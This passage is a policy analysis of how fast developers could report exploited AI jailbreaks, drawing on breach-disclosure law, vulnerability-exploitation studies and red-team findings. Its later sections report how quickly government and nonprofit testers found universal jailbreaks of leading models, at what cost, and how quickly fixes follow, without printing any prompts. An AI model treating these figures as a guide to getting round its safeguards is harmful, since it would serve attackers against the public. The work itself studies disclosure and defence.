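*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, found no amendment in which a company confirmed a material impact, while Debevoise found two. Greenberg Traurig may be counting only financial effects. It also points out that the amendments don't give the date the company learned the new facts, so outsiders can't tell whether the update was on time. Some incidents take several updates. For example, River Financial Corp amended its June 2026 filing three times, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

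### Too many reports, and one false reassurance

Companies raised false alarms more often than they made false statements. Of the 26 companies that used the form for material incidents, 17 never identified a material impact. Greenberg Traurig suggests that some companies filed because they feared the SEC would second-guess a decision not to file.

On 21 May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to switch from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 for incidents they hadn't found to be material. Debevoise's counts show a large change.

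| 2024 filings | Before the statement | After the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that named a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

The first column includes a few filings from December 2023. The share of Item 1.05 filings that initially named a material impact rose from 12% to 56%. The number of filings is small, but the SEC seems to have reduced unnecessary reports under the mandatory item by giving cautious companies somewhere else to report, without lengthening the deadline.

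The change may have gone too far. compliancehub.wiki (2026), summarizing a later Debevoise count, reports that 29 companies had disclosed incidents under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, only three more companies used the mandatory Item 1.05 in almost 17 months. Perhaps few incidents were material, or perhaps companies found it convenient to disclose voluntarily and never decide whether an incident was material. An AI law with a separate channel for uncertain cases would face the same problem, and the authority would need to follow up on the cases reported there.

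An early report can also mislead when the company already has the facts. The bank Flagstar suffered a cyberattack in January 2021, before the four-day rule existed. On 25 January it said in a filing that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account details. It corrected the filing on 9 February. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

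The company already had the information, so more time wouldn't have prevented this error. The SEC found that staff who decided on disclosures had received regular updates but had no guidance on judging whether an incident was material. The case also shows the danger of reassuring language. Bisogni found similar phrases in many letters to customers and thinks companies use them to play down future harm. If attackers were exploiting a jailbreak, a first-day report of "no evidence of harm" would mean very little, because any harm would probably be on systems the developer can't see.

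### Longer deadlines in California and Europe

In January 2015, California extended the deadline for clinics, hospices and other health facilities to report a breach of medical information to the state health department and the patient from five business days to 15. Greene, Gee and colleagues (2014) explained in *Good News* that providers often found it hard to investigate and respond within five days.

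Greene and colleagues, who wrote for a law firm that advises healthcare providers, give no figures on how often early reports were wrong. Bisogni's data don't provide them either. In Bisogni's sample, 85% of healthcare letters took more than 15 days in a year when California's limit was five business days, but that figure combines four states, so it doesn't show how many Californian clinics complied.

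The complaint is believable, because the old rule required a full report to both the patient and the regulator within a week. California responded by tripling both deadlines, though it could have kept a five-day deadline for a short notice to the health department and allowed more time for the details. Patients may now wait three weeks for a warning that some of them could have used in the first week.

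The GDPR lets companies report a breach in phases. The 72-hour notice should describe the breach and its likely consequences and, where possible, give the number of people affected. Regulators hold the best evidence on what a 72-hour report can contain, because they could compare the first phase of each notice with the last. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call on regulators to publish more about reported breaches. Data on how many companies report in phases, and how often the later phases contradict the first, would be especially useful for setting AI deadlines.

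European governments are moving toward longer deadlines. The Commission has proposed replacing the 72-hour deadline with 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Member governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and three-way talks, known as a trilogue, come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 3 November, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (Diario Sabemos, 2026) reported that the Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report. It added that no obligation had changed yet, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

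One more day would probably add little to a first report. Half the companies in the SEC record took 4.5 business days or longer, and most of them still couldn't identify a material impact. The higher threshold would have a larger effect because it would eliminate a whole class of reports. That might help regulators who receive too many trivial notices, but companies would have to judge the risk correctly when they know least about it.

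### Judging the investigation instead of the clock

Some lawyers think that counting days is the wrong approach. Yahng (2025), in *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock*, looks at US state laws that require notice "without unreasonable delay" but set no number of days. In several 2024 cases, judges let lawsuits go ahead largely because other courts had found delays of similar length long enough to support a claim. In one case, a California health organization had allegedly taken 139 days to disclose a breach. The court cited earlier cases in which five and nine months had been enough and ten days had not.

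Yahng objects that the same number of days can reflect very different conduct. If 139 days is automatically unreasonable, a company that investigates carefully for 140 days has broken the rule, while one that does nothing for 138 days and then sends a letter may not have. Yahng also argues that rigid limits encourage hasty notices, which might frighten people whose data was not taken or miss some victims, who then take no precautions. Yahng thinks courts should instead examine what the company was doing, considering factors such as the number of people affected, the complexity of the systems, the risk of harm and the time needed to find contact details.

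This is a good argument against treating delay as proof of negligence, but a weaker one against deadlines. Yahng concedes that a four-month delay would be hard to justify in the vast majority of cases. The article is mainly about notices to individuals, which need to be accurate because people act on them without other information. A regulator, however, can read a provisional report, ask questions and wait for the next one.

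The main objection to vague standards is that they are hard to enforce. Yahng cites the legal scholar David Golubock, who notes that many state laws leave courts to decide what is unreasonable. Golubock adds that "even delays of weeks" may not be enough for a successful claim. Yahng also cites Michael Bloom, who expects that an upper limit would make companies notify people sooner. Bloom still prefers a flexible standard, because a company that could report in five days may treat a 30-day limit as permission to wait. The healthcare letters in Bisogni's sample give some support to that concern.

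Enforcement would be even harder for jailbreaks. A customer who receives a late letter can see that it is late and sue, but the victim of a jailbroken model may never learn that the developer knew about the jailbreak. Reports under the state AI laws are also confidential, so only a regulator could judge whether the investigation was reasonable. The regulator would need access to the developer's records and staff who could understand them, and the attack would probably be over before it reached a decision.

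Florida's breach law combines a flexible standard with a fixed limit. Companies must notify people without unreasonable delay, and within 30 days at the latest. For an exploited jailbreak, a fixed limit makes most sense for the early warning, because it needs few facts and a careful investigation would add little to it. A regulator could judge the final report by the quality of the investigation and set an outer limit to prevent endless extensions.

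The acceptable reasons for delay would also need to change. Yahng describes a proposal by the researcher Carol Hayes to accept delays that help the police or give a company time it needs to determine the scope of a breach or restore its systems. The police might well want time to watch attackers who are using a jailbreak. But a developer shouldn't wait for a new filter before warning a victim, because the victim may be able to shut out the intruder before the filter is ready.

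### What a report can contain at each stage

The table estimates what a developer could report about an exploited jailbreak 24 hours, 72 hours and two weeks after detection. The 72-hour and two-week rows draw on the SEC filings, California's experience and Bisogni's letters. None of those sources has data on reports at 24 hours, so the 24-hour row is an extrapolation.

| Time since detection | Fairly reliable | Provisional | Usually too early to know |
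| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | That someone appears to be exploiting the model, which model it is, when staff noticed, and whom to contact | Whether the attack is continuing, and any victims named in the logs | Total harm, and who the attackers are |
| 72 hours | What kind of misuse it is, which accounts staff have blocked, and which victims they have warned | When it started, how many accounts and victims it involves, and whether the first fix works | Total harm, and who the attackers are |
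| Two weeks | The main timeline, the known victims, and test results for the fix | The full number of victims, and the harm to each | Losses that victims haven't discovered, and often who the attackers are |

Developers of hosted models have an advantage over the companies in these records because they can read the attackers' requests in their own logs, if they have kept them. A hacked retailer may need weeks to reconstruct what an intruder copied, but a developer may know within a day what the attackers asked for. It will usually take longer to establish what they did with the answers.

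Two weeks will not always be enough for a final report. In Bisogni's sample, companies took an average of 45 days to give notice of breaches by insiders and 33 days for accidental disclosures, probably because deliberate wrongdoing takes longer to investigate. Exploiting a jailbreak is always deliberate and often involves several accounts. Developers would need to be able to correct a final report filed at two weeks, and a developer that names a suspected foreign state in a warning in the first few days should state how sure it is.

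The threshold for a report should depend on facts that the developer can know by the deadline. Only seven of the 26 companies in the SEC record identified a material impact in their first filing, and the companies were assessing damage to their own business, whereas a developer would have to estimate damage to others. If a law requires a report within 72 hours only for incidents above a certain level of harm, many developers won't know by then whether an incident qualifies. A threshold based on confirmed exploitation of a real target would be easier to apply in that time.

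## Measurements of how attackers respond to disclosure

Even an accurate and timely report could help attackers, by teaching new ones about a jailbreak or showing current ones that the developer has noticed them. Researchers have measured how publishing software flaws affects attacks. There is much less evidence on confidential reports, and most of it comes from individual leaks.

### Attacks before and after publication

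Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each, from November 2002 to December 2003. They picked 328 known flaws at random and used published attack signatures to identify attempts to exploit each one. By comparing how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next, they estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

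That estimate appears to contain a sign error. In the paper's averages, attacks on published flaws fall from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect is about 0.25, which is smaller than the reported standard error of 0.33 and could easily be chance. A separate regression, which removes lasting differences between flaws, estimates the effect at 0.11. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws, and honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organization. The study is therefore weak evidence that publication increases attacks, and it doesn't show by how much.

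Arora and colleagues found that when a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average, compared with 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. They suggest that attackers learn from the patch. This matters less for a hosted model, because the fix stays on the developer's servers, where attackers can't take it apart.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), found that the way a flaw becomes public affects when attacks happen more than how many there are. It compared flaws that finders announced to everyone at once ("full disclosure") with flaws that they first reported privately ("limited disclosure"). The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's article in LSE Business Review. The alerts date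 from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

Attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that firms put countermeasures in place faster and that attackers moved on to other flaws, so they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many other flaws were being disclosed and security staff were busy.

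Customers of a hosted model have no fix to install, so publishing a jailbreak that attackers are already exploiting would lead to earlier attacks but do little to protect customers sooner. Other developers whose models have the same weakness would benefit from hearing about it, but a confidential report could reach them too.

Neither study isolates flaws that attackers were already using, which are the closest match for an exploited jailbreak. Bilge and Dumitraş did, in research summarized in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). In data from 11 million computers, they found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. That is the largest increase, not the typical one, and 18 flaws is a small sample. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that publication does no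 harm once attackers know about a flaw, since a few skilled attackers may have been the only ones using it for most of a year.

Publication seems much less dangerous when vendors keep up with fixes. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large US technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change.

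The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Part of that fall is automatic, because if a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The safer conclusion is that the surge in disclosures didn't cause a surge in attacks. Attackers probably hadn't found most of the extra flaws, so this is only limited reassurance about a jailbreak that attackers are already using and that still works.

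The economic models predicted that the threat of publication would make vendors patch sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates disclosure between finders and vendors. Each day, a vendor without a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. For a vendor that would otherwise have had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, this would cut the average wait from 50 days to about 20.

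### How quickly attackers move now

Most of these studies use data from before 2012, and attackers have become much faster since. Several security companies have published recent figures. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data on attacks against its customers' working servers. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from Rapid7, and *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports data from CrowdStrike. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers flaws in the company's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

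| Company | Exploited flaws covered | When attacks came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdSec | 332 flaws, from late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day of publication, 27% in 2–7 days, 22% in 8–30 days |
| Rapid7 | Third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week of disclosure |
| CrowdStrike | Flaws with public proof-of-concept code | 91% within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication |

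CrowdSec's figures add up to 63% within a week, fairly close to Rapid7's 71%. All these percentages exclude flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority. They measure how fast attackers move once they decide to use a flaw, not how likely they are to use it.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant found a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins a week before the patch on average. The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws exploited secretly long before a patch can pull the mean below zero, so a negative mean does not show that attackers nearly always act before publication or that publication no longer matters. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before the patch and three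 others 10 days after it, the mean is minus 7.5 days, even though three of the four attacks came after the patch.

VulnCheck's data fit this explanation. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in 2025, attackers exploited 28.96% of the catalog's newly added flaws on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. So for about three-quarters of exploited flaws, the first known attack came after publication.

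Recorded exploitation dates are often poor evidence of when attacks began. VulnCheck's median time from publication to a listing in its catalog fell from 120 days to 80. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a fall from 8.5 days to 5 for CISA's catalog. The two catalogs cover different flaws, and a listing date shows when the catalog added a flaw, not when attacks on it began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 exploited flaws and found that most of the exploitation dates were catalog listings. Only 875 came from first-hand observations, such as a honeypot detecting an attack. In an early version of their data, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates when someone had published an exploit. The trend toward faster attacks is probably real, since several independent sources show it, but precise averages are unreliable.

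Individual cases vary a lot. In April 2026, attackers first exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many AI models, about 36 hours after its security advisory appeared in a public index. A rule requiring publication within 24 hours would have given attackers that much time, and a 72-hour deadline for warning users would have expired a day and a half after the first attack.

In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, leaked before the fixes came out on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of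 mass exploitation. A leak therefore doesn't always lead to disaster in the first few days, though the defenders' unusually strong reaction may have limited the harm in this case.

For an exploited jailbreak, the important question is whether new attackers can start using it before the developer blocks it. In the invented parcel-company case, the developer confirmed the exploitation on day 22 and blocked the jailbreak with a filter on day 25. If it had published the details on day 22 and jailbreaks behaved like the flaws in CrowdSec's data, new attackers who wanted to use the jailbreak would often have started before day 25. Researchers would need to test separately whether jailbreaks spread that way.

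### How long finders wait before publishing

People who find flaws in other companies' software have had to settle the same question in their disclosure policies. The table shows the disclosure windows three of them use.

| Finder | Ordinary flaw | Flaw that attackers already exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner or later than 45 days, case by case |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days |
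| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 | 7 days |

CERT/CC discloses vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, which it describes as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time to respond. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer, but only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. When Google introduced the seven-day limit in 2013, it argued that attackers compromise more computers every day an exploited flaw stays secret and unpatched.

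Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software, not jailbreaks of the models themselves. The new policy responds to the speed and scale at which AI can find flaws. Until the end of 2026, it sets a 90-day deadline. A vendor that is making progress can get another 14 days, or another seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The seven-day window applies even if the vendor considers the flaw minor, provided Anthropic has credible evidence of exploitation.

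Project Zero and Anthropic both publish sooner when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even though Bilge and Dumitraş recorded a 100,000-fold increase in attacks after disclosure. The reasoning is that secrecy protects users less once attacks have begun, and that users who know about the flaw can disconnect a device or look for intruders. These reasons apply mainly to software on customers' own machines.

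A seven-day deadline is also hard to meet. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws where evidence of exploitation came before evidence of a patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days. A fix arrived within a week for 27 of them and within 30 days for 49. The true gaps were probably longer, because most of the recorded exploitation dates are later than the actual start of exploitation. A strict seven-day limit would have forced disclosure of at least half of these flaws before a fix was available.

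Customers then have to install the fix. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws. A CISA directive described by VulnCheck recommends patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or other signs of high risk. Finders withhold details to give customers time to install the fix. Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and Project Zero does the same when the vendor meets its deadline.

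In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw it finds within a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement lists the vendor, the product and the date of the report, but no technical details. If this does little to help attackers, a similarly brief early warning about a jailbreak should be fairly safe even if it leaks. But a jailbreak may be easier to rediscover than a software flaw, since anyone with an account can try prompts until one works.

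### Sending unpatched flaws to governments

None of the evidence so far is about confidential reports to an authority. Such reports became controversial in October 2023, when more than 50 security experts published an open letter on the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act. In it, they asked lawmakers to reconsider the duty to report exploited flaws to government agencies within 24 hours.

The letter objected that dozens of agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which would attract criminals and hostile states. It also warned that governments might use the list for spying or surveillance, and that vendors might become less willing to hear from researchers because each report could trigger a legal deadline. The experts wanted lawmakers either to drop the reporting duty or to change it so that agencies couldn't use the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes and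 vendors would report within 72 hours of a fix becoming available.

The last proposal would greatly reduce the danger of a leak, but it would also make an early warning much less useful. If a fix takes three weeks, the authority would hear nothing while the attacks were going on. Victims of a jailbreak might then depend entirely on the developer to warn them.

The fear that governments will misuse vulnerability reports draws on China's experience. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* noted that Chinese state-backed groups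 were using more zero-days and attributed the rise in part to the new rules. The link is plausible, but Microsoft inferred it from the timing and didn't trace particular attacks to particular reports.

China also appears to take the rule seriously. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers reported Log4Shell to the software's maintainers but the company didn't promptly tell the ministry.

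China's rule covers flaws that no attacker has found, so a report can give an intelligence service a flaw that no other attacker knows about. The European rule covers only flaws that a malicious actor is already exploiting. That information can still be valuable to a spy agency, especially if only one rival state knows about the flaw, but it is less valuable and usually for a shorter time. A law requiring developers to report every jailbreak their own testers find would be closer to China's rule, and the letter's objections would apply to it more strongly.

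Defenders of the European rule have three main replies. The first is that the reports contain little information. The 24-hour warning has to state that exploitation is happening and, where applicable, in which EU countries the product is available. Even the 72-hour notice has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. Someone who stole the warning would learn that a product had a weakness, but would still have to find it.

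The second reply is that only one national response team and ENISA see a report at first. Third, that team can hold a report back. The Commission adopted a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, on 11 December 2025 to specify when. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists three grounds for a delay:

- the nature of the information itself justifies holding it back
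- the team due to receive it can't guarantee that it will stay confidential
- the reporting platform is down or an intruder has compromised it.

The delegated act could take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected. It doesn't change the manufacturer's 24-hour deadline, because only authorities can use the pause. That restriction seems right, because a developer that could delay its own report on security grounds would be tempted to find such grounds whenever the report was embarrassing.

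These safeguards address the objection about leaks better than the one about spying. Restricting who receives a report doesn't help if the first recipient might misuse it, and a national response team may have close ties to its country's intelligence service. Leaving out the technical details helps against both, because an agency that wanted to misuse a model couldn't do much with a report that omitted the jailbreak.

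### Leaks from confidential channels

The European platform opened only in September 2026, so it has almost no track record. Older systems do, and some of them have leaked.

In 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted draft CERT/CC reports to a public mailing list. CERT/CC had shared the drafts in confidence with the affected vendors. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read about 185 non-public flaws in its bug tracker and had probably used one of them to attack Firefox users. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it did not notify the plants until June.

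The most useful record comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes its monthly patches. In 2012, after attack code for a serious Windows flaw appeared online, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking confidential material. Microsoft investigated possible leaks again after attacks on its Exchange email server in 2021 and its SharePoint software in 2025. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government.

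These cases allow a rough estimate of how often such a system leaks. The program ran about 200 monthly rounds from its start in late 2008 to mid-2025. One confirmed leak is a rate of 0.5% per round, and also counting the two suspected leaks raises it to 1.5%. Both rates are below the 2% that the earlier cost model assumed for a confidential report, and far below the 29% or more needed to justify a longer deadline in that model.

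The estimate could easily be too low, because it leaves out leaks that nobody noticed. A thief also has little time to use the flaws the program shares, because Microsoft is about to fix them, so an unfixed jailbreak would be more tempting. On the other hand, the program gives dozens of members technical details that an early warning could leave out. Even if the true rate were ten times the estimate, it would only be 5% to 15%, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to keep reports short and limit who receives them than to delay them.

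### Attackers who learn that someone has noticed them

A report can also alert people already exploiting a flaw. They might delete evidence, switch to another company's model, or rush to finish the attack before the developer stops them.

The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange show how damaging a rush to exploit flaws can be. A Chinese state-backed group had been quietly exploiting the flaws since January. A few days before Microsoft released patches on 2 March, the attacks became much more widespread and other groups joined in. Microsoft looked for a leak because the attackers may have learned that a fix was coming, but the cause of the increase remains unproven.

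For hosted models, the developer's own countermeasures are more likely to alert attackers than a confidential report is. An attacker whose account or jailbreak suddenly stops working can guess why. The concern about alerting attackers is therefore mostly about when to block them. A developer could report first and block a few hours later, giving the police a chance to ask for logs or a longer delay. But attackers could keep using the model in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if the likely harm is small or the developer can prevent it in other ways.

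Several laws allow notice to wait for an investigation or for national security.

| Law | Ground for delay | Whose notice can wait | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most US state breach laws | Police decide that notice would impede a criminal investigation | People affected | Until the police no longer object |
| US health privacy law | Police state that notice would impede an investigation or damage national security | People affected, the health department and the media | The time the police specify in writing, or 30 days after a spoken request |
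| SEC rule | The Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety | Investors and the public | 30 days, then 30 more, then 60 in extraordinary cases. Longer only by SEC order |
| GDPR | Early disclosure would unnecessarily hamper an investigation | People affected | None fixed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity grounds | Other national response teams and, exceptionally, ENISA | As long as strictly necessary |

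In nearly every case, the delay applies to notices to a wide audience, such as customers or investors, and someone in government already knows about the incident. Under the state laws and the SEC rule, a company needs a decision from the police or the Attorney General to get a delay, so in practice it has to tell them early and in confidence. The danger of alerting attackers is therefore a reason to report quickly and confidentially, because otherwise nobody can judge whether other notices should wait.

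Such delays also leave customers uninformed. On 19 April 2024, AT&T learned that someone claimed to have stolen its customers' call records. The stolen records covered nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the breach on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. By then the police had arrested at least one person. The delay may have helped them, and call records from 2022 didn't put most customers in immediate danger.

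A victim whose network still has an intruder in it is in a much worse position. If a warning could end the attack, an 84-day delay would be indefensible. The police might still object that the victim's reaction could reveal the investigation to the intruder, so they may want a say in how and when the developer gives the warning. A law could give them that say for a few hours or days and require a separate decision, with written reasons, for anything longer.

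## Tests of how fast jailbreaks are found, spread and fixed

Software flaws are only a rough guide to jailbreaks, but several groups have tested AI models directly. These tests give a fairly good idea of how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. Evidence on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, and how long shared ones keep working, comes mostly from a few cases.

### Hours and dollars to find a jailbreak

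The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. Both tests covered biological misuse, which developers defend unusually well, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI's times as 5 hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards against ordinary crime may therefore be much weaker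 than the best results suggest.

The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated how much money an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as hacking, even if it failed in other domains.

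| Tester and model | Domain | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, first of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Yes |
| AISI, system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Yes |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Every domain tested | $58, or $24 for cyber alone | Yes |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons and cyber | Under $300 | Yes |
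| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and cyber | Over $14,000, if one exists | No |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested 1,000 random candidates and 500 guided by experts. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries doesn't prove that no candidate works. If 3 in every 1,000 candidates worked and each try were independent, the search would have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

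According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. AISI's testers are experts, so their times are a better guide to a state-backed group than FAR.AI's dollar figures, which describe an attacker who makes little effort.

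Automation may soon make hours of expert time a poor measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The newest models resist most single attempts. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of at least one success against the first model and 12 against the second. The extra tries give the first model's developer more time to notice the attacker, but only if somebody is monitoring for failed attempts. A single success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

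### Blocking one jailbreak and preventing the next

In 2024, researchers tested "rapid response" defenses, which learn from jailbreaks that people have already used. They found that a few examples could be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Those experiments used older models, but developers still work similarly. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again. Penligent reports that OpenAI dealt with AISI's specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before release, though AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

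None of these accounts gives how many hours a fix took after the report. The nearest thing to a published time comes from Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic brought the model back by 1 July with a new classifier. The suspension lasted less than a month, and part of that time may have gone to the dispute with the US government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly developers respond.

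Google doubts that a disclosure program is the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so this reply and the leaderboard aren't independent.

The two sides seem to be describing different tasks. Blocking a known jailbreak can be quick, as OpenAI's fixes before the GPT-5.6 launch suggest. Making a model resist undiscovered jailbreaks takes much longer. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, which supports Google's point. But it found that every weakness in the other models belonged to a known class with an existing defense, so Google could probably have prevented many of the jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A long repair also leaves people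 at risk for longer, which is a reason to warn them sooner.

A developer can also block a jailbreak quickly by making its filters more cautious, but this also affects legitimate users. Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones, and Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the blocked requests come from people defending their own systems, so a crude filter that is acceptable for a few days may block too much legitimate work to keep for longer.

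How much a quick block helps depends on how soon attackers find another jailbreak. Suppose they start looking only when the old one stops working. They then have a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

time to block ÷ (time to block + time to find the next one).

The table applies this formula to AISI's two times and to a model that would take 200 hours to break. The last column uses the 25 days between first use and the filter in the invented parcel-company case.

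| Time to find the next jailbreak | Blocked 24 hours after first use | Blocked after 72 hours | Blocked after 25 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| 200 hours | 11% | 26% | 75% |

Faster blocking makes a large difference only if the model is hard to break and the developer notices the attack early. Attackers who can find a replacement in an afternoon will have a working jailbreak most of the time even if the developer blocks each one within 24 hours, so a fix may not end the danger. The formula underestimates how often attackers have a working jailbreak if they keep spares, and overestimates it if blocking also makes them lose their accounts.

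### Transfer to other models

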